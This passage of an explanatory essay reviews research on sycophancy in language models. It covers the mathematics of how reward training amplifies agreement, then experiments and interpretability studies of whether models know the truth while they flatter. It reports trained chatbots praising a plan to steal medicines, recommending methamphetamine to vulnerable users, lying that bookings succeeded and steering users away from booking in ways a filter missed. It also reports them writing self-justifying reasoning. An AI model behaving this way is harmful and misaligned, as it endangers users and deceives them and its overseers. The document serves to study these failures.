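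An older experiment with poems also suggests that models accept errors they have the knowledge to correct. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could match to the right poet, then asked for an analysis of each poem while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with the mistake, as when one discussed John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath. However, they may not have used what they knew about authorship unless asked about it directly.

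### How training enlarges a small preference

A developer wants to raise a model's rewards without changing it so much that it stops writing sensible text. The standard way to describe this is that, for each message, training looks for the reply probabilities that maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives reply *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability that the trained model does. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained model's replies. It is zero if training has changed nothing. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes distance from the starting model, so a smaller β lets training change the model more.

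Suppose training has found the best balance. Take one reply, *A*, that agrees with the user and another, *C*, that corrects them, with rewards *r*(*A*) and *r*(*C*). Now move a sliver of probability from *C* to *A*. For each unit of probability moved, the average reward changes by *r*(*A*) − *r*(*C*), and the penalty changes by β × [log(π(*A*)/π₀(*A*)) − log(π(*C*)/π₀(*C*))]. If these two amounts differed, moving a little probability one way or the other would be an improvement, and the balance would not have been the best one. So they must be equal, and rearranging gives

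π(*A*)/π(*C*) = π₀(*A*)/π₀(*C*) × exp((*r*(*A*) − *r*(*C*))/β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(reward gap/β). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a different paper from the one on in-context updating, build their analysis on this known result. (They use β for the inverse of the quantity here, so their formula multiplies by β where this one divides.)

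A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. A starting model is equally likely to agree with a mistaken user or to correct them, and β is 0.1. The developer's primary signal gives correction 0.2 more reward than agreement. Training on that signal alone multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(−2), or 0.14, so the model agrees 12% of the time. The developer then adds a thumbs-up signal, as OpenAI did in April 2025. In this example, the new signal gives agreement 0.3 more reward than correction. If the two signals are averaged, agreement gets 0.05 more reward than correction. Training the starting model on that average multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5), or 1.65, so the model agrees 62% of the time.

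| Weight of the thumbs signal | Reward advantage of agreeing | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 20% | −0.10 | 27% |
| 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | +0.05 | 62% |
| 100% | +0.30 | 95% |

Agreement more than doubles when the thumbs signal has only a fifth of the weight, even though the combined reward still favours correction. Without knowing the weights OpenAI used, outsiders cannot say which row is closest to what happened.

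The last row represents quite a mild preference. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers *A* to *C* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*C*)))). On that assumption, a gap of 0.3 means that raters choose the agreeing reply 57% of the time. A model trained on their choices, with β at 0.1, gives the agreeing reply 95% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the replies, the six-point effect in the crowdworkers' data could raise a model's rate of agreeing from 50% to 92%.

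The formula has no term for what the model knows. Training only has to make some of the replies the starting model could already write more likely and others less likely. A model could therefore learn to praise people for stopping their medication while remaining just as able to explain why stopping is dangerous.

But the formula does not show that a real model keeps its knowledge after training, because it treats the model as a list of replies with adjustable probabilities. In a real network, the weights that produce replies people approve of also affect other replies, and changing them may damage the model's judgement.

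Knowledge can partly protect a model from becoming flattering if its replies already follow that knowledge. If the starting model would agree with the mistaken user only 1% of the time, the equal mixture of signals raises this to just 1.6%, but the thumbs signal alone would raise it to 17%.

### When the reward favours agreement

A real model can agree or disagree in many ways, and each reply can earn a different reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement exactly when, across the starting model's replies, agreeing is positively correlated with exp(reward/β). When training is gentle (large β), this essentially means that agreeing replies score higher on average. When training is hard (small β), a few replies with exceptionally high rewards can matter more than the average.

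Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing replies score −0.2, and the remaining tenth, perhaps the most charming, score 0.3. Agreeing replies then average −0.15, so the ratings seem to favor correction. With β at 1, training reduces agreement from 50% to 47%. With β at 0.1, agreement rises to 68%, because training makes the replies that score 0.3 much more common. A developer who checked only that corrections scored higher on average would miss this increase.

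Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, while the corrections scored higher on the majority.

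The researchers next let a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, writing more replies made the chosen one sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. But all the questions had factual answers. If raters find unwarranted praise for a personal decision harder to spot than a wrong answer about geography, reward models may favour agreement more strongly on personal matters.

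Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when users rate the replies to their own messages, because users tend to like replies that repeat their misconceptions, which independent raters would at least sometimes recognise. Thumbs-up ratings always come from the user who wrote the message. The conjecture is plausible, but they have not tested it.

In theory, the developer can fix this simply by subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop training from making them more common. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.05 on agreement would bring the agreement rate back from 62% to 50%. However, the penalty should apply only when the user is mistaken, so the developer needs a way to detect both the mistake and the agreement during training, and the model can learn to exploit any detection errors.

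### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on approval to see how far it would go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. A second language model played the users. They built four settings:

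- In therapy conversations, a user described a temptation such as gambling, drug use or violence and wanted encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see.
- In advice conversations, a user was unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking or neglecting their medication.
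- In political conversations, the user's question revealed their opinions.

In each round of training, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, who rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to make the first kind more likely and the second less likely, using Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which can learn from single replies marked good or bad. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings levelled off.

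Within a few rounds, the chatbot behaved badly in all four settings. It encouraged the therapy users' worst impulses. In one example, it told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to take medicines from work and sell them was clever. It told people that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It left out the drawbacks of risky actions, and more of the simulated users took those actions. It also agreed with extreme political views.

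At first, every simulated user rewarded this conduct, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Most were independent people who gave good ratings to good advice. The rest were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and gave good ratings when it encouraged them. The chatbot could read notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the chatbot learned to give that group harmful encouragement and still advised the others properly.

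One model, trained with 10% of users in the vulnerable group, strongly advised against methamphetamine when a user who had never tried it asked whether to use it. After the researchers added two lines describing the user as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance and likely to treat its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug and dismissed the risks as myths.

### What the trained chatbot still knew

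This comparison comes close to the best test of whether a model fails to detect what is good for the user or detects it and fails to act on it, because the question and the facts about the drug stayed the same. The added lines should have made the model more careful, but instead they indicated which kind of rater it was dealing with. When asked in general terms whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, the trained model answered no. Training on approval had evidently not erased what the model could say about drugs or its ability to give most people sensible advice.

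A chatbot may need no idea of vulnerability to tell users apart, only a feature that predicts who will give a good rating. Williams and colleagues found that the chatbot could target users just as well with a cue that had nothing to do with vulnerability. In one version, half the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the only visible difference between the groups was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red, and it learned faster than when the notes described gullibility.

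The researchers think the model may have learned more slowly with gullible users because the word "gullible" made it especially careful at the start of training, so it took longer to come across the harmful replies that would earn good ratings. If so, the model initially responded sensibly to vulnerability, and training reversed that response.

In another version, the opening messages of the two groups were identical, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they talked. It gave harmful encouragement in 75% of its conversations with users who would reward it and 20% of those with users who would not. Real companies cannot rely on notes that label people as gullible, but an assistant can learn a lot about a user from conversation.

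Training seems to have changed the chatbot's reasoning as well as its replies. The researchers asked it to think in a private scratchpad before answering, which it had not done during training. For users who would reward encouragement, it nearly always argued in the scratchpad that the harmful advice was good for them. One user had been clean for three days, was exhausted and feared losing his job, and the chatbot reasoned that a small amount of methamphetamine would help him keep it. For a user with the same history but a more independent character, it reasoned about relapse, his family and other ways to stay alert.

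Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who build elaborate justifications for what they already want to do. They then tried a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that the user would die if he took the drug. The chatbot still generally recommended the drug, sometimes claiming that the doctors were wrong. In one of 20 attempts, its reasoning led it to advise against the drug.

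The chatbot's claim in these scratchpads that the drug is good for this user looks more like an excuse for a reply it was going to give anyway than a mistaken belief. The claim flips when two lines about the user's personality change, even though everything about the drug stays the same. Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and the researchers had to use an extreme prompt to get more than vague appeals to the user's benefit. Even so, anyone who asked this chatbot to explain itself would have received a mistaken account of what was good for the user. Evidently, a model that fails to act on what it knows can also give reasons that don't reflect that knowledge, so asking it to think first doesn't guarantee that it will use what it knows.

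Standard tests missed most of this. The trained chatbots scored about the same as before on two tests of sycophancy and one of offensive language, and when only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the remaining differences disappeared. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it rated as harmful before each round of training usually reduced the bad behaviour. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about reservations and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag. Any plan to replace users' approval with a model's judgement, as Barnett's argument suggests, would have to deal with such failures.

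The experiment shows what training on approval can do, but it doesn't show what such training has done to any commercial chatbot. The researchers told the model playing a vulnerable user that this person wanted the chatbot to affirm a harmful decision, so they built in the reward for encouragement. Real people's feedback is probably less consistent. The booking system failed every time, and the simulated users who took risks always enjoyed the results. Llama-3-8B is also a small model, although the behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights. Williams and colleagues suspect that engagement training like Chai's may have contributed to at least one real death, but they had no way to test this.

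### How strongly people's ratings favour agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used three collections of human choices between replies to measure how often people prefer the more agreeable one. A language model graded how far each reply validated what the user had said and whether the claim deserved it. In roughly half the pairs or more, the two replies were equally agreeable. Where they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's helpfulness data and in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models. It won only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries.

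Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple story that raters teach models to flatter, especially since much of the preference appeared where agreement was appropriate. This is a fair objection to the claim that people simply like being agreed with. But a 59% preference is slightly stronger than the one that produced 95% agreement in the worked example. It could have a large effect if training were hard enough and the replies were otherwise alike, though real replies seldom are alike in every other way.

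The source of the ratings matters too. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more validating reply by 23.4 percentage points. Raters in Anthropic's data preferred it by 3.4 points, while those in Community Alignment preferred the less validating reply by 2.3 points. Apart from those about medication, many of the worst replies concern morals or relationships, as when someone wants to hear that they were right to cut off their family.

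A model could learn the wrong lesson even from well-judged ratings. If users are usually right, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, and the model may learn that agreement is rewarded whether or not the user is right. A similar error appears in the old story of a neural network that was trained to recognize tanks but learned to recognize cloudy skies, because the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train any models on the data.

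### Flattery without human raters

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge replies, and these models can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts.

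They then trained a small Llama model under these instructions, and another under instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. All 20 values increased inappropriate agreement relative to their opposites, but the researchers had picked them because they seemed likely to favour flattery. Of another 20 values chosen at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

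This error is in the training target and doesn't involve anyone's approval. It also gives some support to the view that models confuse warmth with endorsement, because a language model asked to define supportiveness wrote rules that confuse the two. It might have written different rules if it had been asked what was good for the user over a whole life.

The same study tested 14 finished models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, on 3,298 messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles and messages were artificial, so these figures don't measure how often personalized assistants flatter real people.

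The network was the same with and without the profile, so the increase cannot come from a change in its stored knowledge. The profile may have indicated what the user would like to hear, or it may have made the user's claims seem more credible. Another result favours the first explanation. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those in which the user seemed open to it. Being closed to disagreement is not evidence that the user is right, though the messages also differed in other ways.

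## What models can judge and register while they flatter

If a profile of the user can make the same model agree more often, something besides its knowledge must be shaping its replies. Researchers have looked for that knowledge by comparing a model's advice to a user with its judgement of the same matter from another position, and by examining models' internal activity while a user insisted on something false.

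### The same model as adviser and as judge

Most of the evidence comes from looser comparisons than showing a model its own flattering reply in a new session.

Gemini's treatment of delusions is one of these. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that Gemini rejected Allan Brooks's theory when shown it in a new conversation, but slid into similar talk when journalists tested it. It may have stopped detecting how strange the ideas were, or detected it and gone along with them. To find out, someone would have to stop such a conversation at its worst point and ask Gemini, both there and in a new session, whether the ideas were baseless.

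*FIGS* includes a conversation in which Grok 4.6, a model from xAI, gave opposite verdicts on the same actions. A user had found a notebook with enquiries from private collectors, changed the locks that night, and before dawn warned three contacts about a man called Ren, apparently a relative by marriage. "Tell me that was proportionate," the user wrote. Grok replied that it was, and claimed with more certainty than the evidence supported that a secret sales channel was already running. It repeated its verdict when the user restated the case. A few turns later it answered that the actions had not been proportionate, added that panic is not the same as proportion, and helped the user plan apologies.

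Grok evidently could judge the lockout disproportionate, so a missing concept of proportion is unlikely to explain its first reply. But it may have changed its verdict because the user supplied new details, or because the user had begun to regret the lockout and wanted a different answer.

### Two sides of one quarrel

The ELEPHANT test of social sycophancy makes a more systematic comparison by presenting disputes from r/AmITheAsshole twice, once as the original poster told it and once from the other person's point of view. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses 1,591 of these pairs, counts a failure when a model tells both people that they were not at fault. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models did this in 48% of cases on average.

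*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes clearing both parties to a quarrel as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because favouring two opposing users requires inconsistent moral judgements. This is almost right, but someone can consistently believe that nobody in a quarrel did anything wrong. A very lenient model would therefore clear both parties in many pairs without adjusting its verdict to suit either user. For example, a model that cleared 69% of narrators at random would clear both parties in about 48% of pairs. By the forum's standards, this leniency would still be a mistake, but a different one from siding with the user.

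The two versions also give the model different information. People who describe their own quarrels leave things out, and a model given only one side may not detect what is missing. Someone whose friends describe their break-up separately can easily agree with both. A model that sided with the user for this reason would be making an error of detection, or simply relying too much on the user's account.

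In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang audited the test and extended it to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 showed less of this kind of sycophancy. Perhaps the extra reasoning helps a model work out what the absent person would say, which would suggest that models that answer immediately fail to detect it. But reasoning does not reliably prevent sycophancy. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval used its private reasoning to justify recommending methamphetamine.

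*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that avoids both problems. For each of 60 disputes, the test gives two accounts of the same facts, one from each party. In one dispute, roommates disagree about whether they should wash the dinner dishes straight after the meal or may leave them to soak overnight. The model sees both accounts, one labelled "me" and the other "them", and has to choose a side. The researchers swap the labels and the order of the accounts to make four versions of each dispute, and measure how strongly the model leans towards each answer.

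Neither leniency nor a missing side of the story can explain a preference for the user here, because the model is given both sides and must find against one of them. If a model supports washing up promptly more strongly when the user wants it, it is responding to who the user is. The study treats sycophancy as another case of models failing to ignore biasing information, in this case the user's identity and beliefs. Of the tests on quarrels, this one comes closest to isolating a failure to act on knowledge. A defender of the in-context updating view might still say that the model gives extra credence to the account its user vouches for.

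### Who holds the opinion

The same idea works for factual questions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a model's tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer depended mainly on the user stating an opinion. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. The researchers then took the prompt in which the user claimed the most expertise and rewrote it in the third person, changing nothing else, so that the user was reporting the mistaken view of a professor of computer science. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises this work as finding that first-person wording produced more sycophancy than third-person wording.

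A professor's opinion is equally good evidence whether the professor types it or someone else quotes it. If the models had only been weighing evidence, the change of grammatical person should not have mattered, and claimed expertise should have mattered a great deal. These models were fairly small, however, and the newer commercial models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed credible sources much more often than they followed the user.

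In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice exam questions, first neutrally and then with a false claim from a supposed authority, such as an experienced physician who was confident that option B was correct. GPT-5 adopted the false answer 4% of the time, GPT-4 80% and the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B 94%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. When asked neutrally, it had correctly answered most of the questions it later got wrong, so ignorance explains only a minority of those errors.

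Celebi and colleagues also measured confidence, using the probability a model assigned to each answer. Under pressure, GPT-4's probability for the correct answer fell by 0.51 on average, and its probability for the false answer rose by 0.69. They describe this as a kind of epistemic collapse, as if the model had come to believe the false claim. But these figures measure how likely the model was to write the letter for each answer. A model that had only learned to please users would also become more likely to write the letter that pleases them, regardless of what information it held internally.

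A user's distress about an answer is not evidence that the answer is wrong, so it tests whether a model follows the facts better than a physician's claim, which is at least some evidence. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged correct answers to trivia questions in four ways, which included asking "Are you sure?" and telling the model that its answer was upsetting. Llama-3.2-1B switched to a wrong answer more often after the emotional appeal (52.4%) than after plain doubt (37.8%), while Qwen2.5-1.5B switched more often after plain doubt (49.7%) than after the emotional appeal (37.7%).

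We would expect Llama's pattern from a model that puts the user's feelings above the facts. Qwen seems instead to defer too readily to doubt, as though being questioned were a sign that it had made a mistake. Yet when the first answer was wrong and the user challenged it in the same ways, Qwen reached the right answer only 12.5% of the time and Llama 14.0%. We can't safely generalise from two tiny models about which kind of pressure works, but the results suggest that similar behaviour can have different causes in different models.

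### Heads, probes and silencing

Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether a model registers an error while agreeing with it. "Register" here means that some internal activity reliably differs between true and false claims, and does not imply awareness.

A language model represents each word or fragment of a word as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds information to it. After the last layer, the list for the final word or fragment of the prompt determines what the model will write next. Each layer contains components called attention heads, which copy information from earlier parts of the text to the current position. One head might copy the name of a person mentioned two sentences ago, and another might copy the opinion the user just expressed. Models have from a few hundred to several thousand heads, depending on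 their size.

Researchers train probes on these numbers and often score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Many probes detect a direction, a pattern across the numbers that is stronger when, for example, a statement is false.

To learn whether the model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to alter the model's internal activity. They can ablate, or silence, a head by replacing its output with zeros or its average. They can remove a direction from the running list, or steer the model by adding more of it. In patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy some of the activity from one run into the other. If the reply changes, the part they altered plays a role in producing it.

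### Heads that respond to falsehood

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses these methods to examine whether a model that agrees with a false belief failed to detect the error or detected it and agreed anyway. This single-author preprint covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

Pandey first gave the models trivia questions with a user's proposed answer, followed by "Am I correct?" The user was right in half of these prompts. He ranked each model's heads by how much their output differed between prompts where the user was right and prompts where the user was wrong. He then made a second ranking using different trivia, written as statements for the model to mark true or false, with no user opinion included. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance.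 Across the twelve models, the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads.

Some heads may be active in every task. When Pandey compared the user's trivia with unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic, the overlap was four to seven times what chance would produce. The overlap was generally larger for tasks that involved judging correctness, at 12 to 25 times chance.

Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on the true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The altered model could therefore still judge statements about as well as before, but it had mostly stopped using that ability to resist the user. This is close to an artificial case of failing to act on knowledge, and it shows that judging statements and resisting mistaken users can be separated in a real network.

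Pandey draws the stronger conclusion that unaltered models register the user's error and agree anyway. The rankings do not quite establish this, because they average over every prompt in which the user was wrong, and Gemma did not agree with the user in most of those. Its heads might respond strongly to the error when the model disagrees and weakly when it agrees. The flattering replies would then reflect a failure to detect the error.

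Another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, supports his conclusion better. It agreed with the mistaken user on every test question, even though something in the network distinguished the errors. Successful resistance therefore can't explain its internal response to them. Of its top 34 heads, 25 appeared in both rankings. A probe trained on its activity when users were right or wrong could also separate true statements from false ones fairly well. Pandey reports scores of 0.83 to 0.85 for this model and two others.

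But Qwen3-8B also scored just 50% on the true-or-false questions, which is what guessing would achieve if half the statements were true. Judging by its answers, it could not tell true from false even when nobody was pressuring it. A probe can find information that the model does not use in either role, so a good probe score does not guarantee that the model would be a good judge.

The shared heads' effect on agreement varies between models. Silencing them reduced agreement by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but increased it in Gemma. When Pandey silenced every head in Gemma and then restored two of the shared ones, its usual rate of agreement returned. These heads seem to carry information about whether a claim is correct, which the rest of the network can use either to resist the user or to go along with them. In the largest models, silencing the shared heads made no more difference than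 silencing random ones. Pandey attributes this to other parts of the network performing the same function, and removing a direction did change those models' replies.

### What further training leaves in place

If training for approval changes a model's replies but not its knowledge, these internal signals should persist when the model flatters more or less. Pandey compared Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that started from the same network but received different post-training.

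| | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with mistaken users | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top heads shared by the two tasks | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Rise in agreement after removing the direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

The last row refers to the direction that separates a user's wrong opinions from correct ones. Agreement fell by about nine tenths while most of the shared heads stayed the same, and interfering with the direction had a larger effect than before. Pandey concludes that the new training masked the mechanism behind sycophancy without removing it. The comparison supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. Llama 3.1 already agreed with users 39% of the time, so it had less room to get worse. Even with the direction removed, Llama 3.3 agreed about 30% of the time, less often than the intact Llama 3.1. Meta had also made other changes to its post-training,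 so we can't tell which change reduced the agreement.

Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B trained further on preferences between replies, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral on Pandey's test. The correlation between its two rankings of heads was almost the same, at 0.848 compared with 0.846 for Mistral. Pandey also trained two small models not to agree with false claims. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, but a probe for the user's errors worked about as well as before on plain false statements.

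These results fit the formula for reward training, which has no term for what the model knows. But they do not show that training leaves all of the model's knowledge intact. A probe could still detect trivia errors even if training had damaged the model's judgement of harder matters, such as whether a particular patient can safely stop taking a drug.

### An opinion that comes before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, followed a user's opinion through the network and got rather different results. They used four-option science questions and kept only those that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user had named a wrong answer. The model therefore yielded to the user in every case they studied, which removes the main doubt about Pandey's rankings.

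The researchers asked each question in three versions: with no opinion, with the user's wrong opinion, and with no opinion but the letters of two answers swapped. Swapping the letters changes which one the model should write without any pressure from a user, so it shows where the network normally determines its answer. They then patched activity from the first version into each of the others, one layer at a time.

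In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, patching the version with exchanged letters had almost no effect until layer 17. From that layer on, it restored the original letter, so this is where the model retrieves its answer. In the version with the user's opinion, patching began to restore the right answer at about layer 12, so the opinion had reached the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

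A small group of early heads carried it there. Probes could detect the user's wrong answer in these heads but could barely detect the correct one. The later heads, which retrieve the correct answer when the user gives no opinion, retrieved the user's answer instead. Silencing a few of the early heads removed most of the agreement and barely reduced accuracy on the plain questions. Chen and colleagues found the same general mechanism in models from Mistral and Google, though it involved more heads in those models.

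On this account, the user's opinion redirects the model's search for an answer, instead of making it suppress a right answer it has already found. The right answer may never come up. Similarly, a doctor asked whether a rash is measles might look for signs of measles and find some. This doesn't fit neatly under either error. The knowledge is in the network, since the model answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion, but nothing shows that it was active while the model was agreeing. However, the probes covered only particular heads, so the correct answer could have been present elsewhere.

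The prompts may partly explain why Chen's results differ from Pandey's. Pandey's user asked "Am I correct?", which invites the model to check, while Chen's user stated a belief and the model had to answer the question itself. If a model registers errors mainly when asked to look for them, the invented user who announces that they have stopped their tablets and wants support is worse off than one who asks whether stopping was wise.

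Chen and colleagues also found that the early heads did the same job when the user described an answer without naming it, or proposed one only after the model had answered correctly. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a separate set of heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted another. This looks more like an override, since the model had already given the correct answer in the conversation. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of challenge in two other small models and found that the most influential heads drew disproportionately on the user's expressions of doubt. Adjusting the output of such heads cut the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B abandoned correct answers from 51.7% to 25.0%.

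### Directions that may mislead

Researchers can easily find a direction in a model's internal activity that seems to represent sycophancy but actually represents something else, or nothing. After their experiment with doubtful and upset users, Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict from this activity, just before the model replied, whether it was about to give in. In a first trial with Qwen, the probe scored 0.81 on the examples used to build it but only 0.53 on new questions, hardly better than guessing. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. The same method could detect perfectly whether a user had challenged the model at all, so it could find a direction that existed.

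They had planned to try changing the models' behaviour by removing the direction, but did not because they found nothing worth removing. They therefore did not show that steering fails, and they do not claim that sycophancy has no internal representation. They looked at one position in two models far smaller than any popular assistant, and the signal might be in individual attention heads or take a more complicated form. Still, their result is a good reason to distrust probes tested only on the examples used to train them.

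*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found another problem by testing models on both a claim and its opposite. Steering a model away from what looked like sycophancy reduced its agreement with one side of evenly balanced opinions by 92% and with the other side by 75%. It also reduced agreement with well-established facts by 20%. The steering direction apparently encoded a general readiness to disagree. A developer who used it to stop a chatbot from approving of bad decisions might also make the chatbot object to good ones.

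It is also unclear whether models represent sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions in the same way. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) generated conversations in which a user pushed back after the assistant had corrected a false claim or declined to endorse an opinion. They trained probes to detect when a model gave way in one kind of conversation, then tested them on the other kind. The probes transferred well in Google's Gemma-3-12B, where the one trained on facts scored 0.91 on opinions, but the equivalent probe in Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.61. Similarly, steering with a direction taken from one kind of sycophancy worked on the other kind in Gemma but much less well in Llama.

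Baez and colleagues took their measurements at the end of each conversation, after the model had replied. Their probes therefore show how a model represents a finished sycophantic reply, which is closer to judging an answer than to composing one. A model could represent the finished reply accurately without having had any such signal before writing it.

### From trivia to a user's interests

Nearly everything researchers have learned about these internal signals comes from questions with a known answer, such as whether Donne wrote a poem or whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Such questions have little in common with whether someone should leave their husband, and Pandey's results suggest that this difference matters. When he tested agreement with contested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads were involved, but they wrote in a different direction.

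He measured how similar two directions were by their cosine, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. At individual heads, the directions for a user's factual errors and for plain false statements had cosines between 0.43 and 0.81. The cosines between directions for facts and opinions stayed below 0.14. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks changed agreement with opinions only slightly, increasing it in Gemma-2-2B and reducing it in Llama 3.3. So a model might have a reliable signal that a user is wrong about a date but no equivalent signal that a plan is bad for that user.

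The medication case contains both kinds of question. "It is safe to stop lithium suddenly" is a factual claim, and the evidence on trivia gives some reason to think a model could register that it is false while agreeing with it. "I was right to stop" also depends on what the user cares about and how the rest of their life is going. No study of truth directions shows whether the model keeps track of those things.

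In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) trained probes to estimate how distressed a model takes its user to be, on a scale of none, mild, and moderate or worse. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B. They split 472 Reddit posts by people seeking support into short pieces, sent these one at a time as a user's messages, and used another language model to label what each reply did.

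As estimated distress rose, the share of Llama's replies that offered facts, skills or explanations fell from 35.8% at the lowest level to 8.3% at the highest. This share also fell in OLMo. Validation of the user's perspective rose from 28.4% to 59.4% in Llama and stayed high at every level in OLMo, though human raters often disagreed about which replies counted as validation. Llama's rate of giving advice stayed about the same, while OLMo's fell.

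In one conversation, a 16-year-old whose girlfriend was pregnant asked Llama what to buy and where to find parenting courses. Llama gave some tips, starting with staying calm, and ended by telling him he was going to be "an amazing dad". When the researchers gave Llama the whole post at once, it suggested parenting courses and financial planning.

These models' replies changed along with an internal estimate of the user's distress, so it is harder to blame excessive comfort on a failure to detect that someone was upset. But the study is correlational. Star and colleagues did not alter the estimate to see whether the replies would change, and a sad message could affect the probe and the reply separately. They also trained the probes on another language model's labels, and the probes tended to find distress where human judges might not. Distressed people also often need more comforting replies.

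Distress is also a poor guide in the case that matters most here. The user who has stopped their tablets says they feel wonderful. An accurate probe for distress would detect none, even if the sudden lift in mood were the first sign of mania. A model that relied on its estimate of distress would likewise have no reason to ask about the psychiatrist.

Star and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered users' age, gender, education and social class from models' internal activity. Apparently no one has published a probe for a model's representation of a user's interests, that is, what would be good for the person over time, whether or not they want it or would enjoy it now. Until someone builds one, claims that a chatbot internally "knows" it is harming a user go beyond the evidence.

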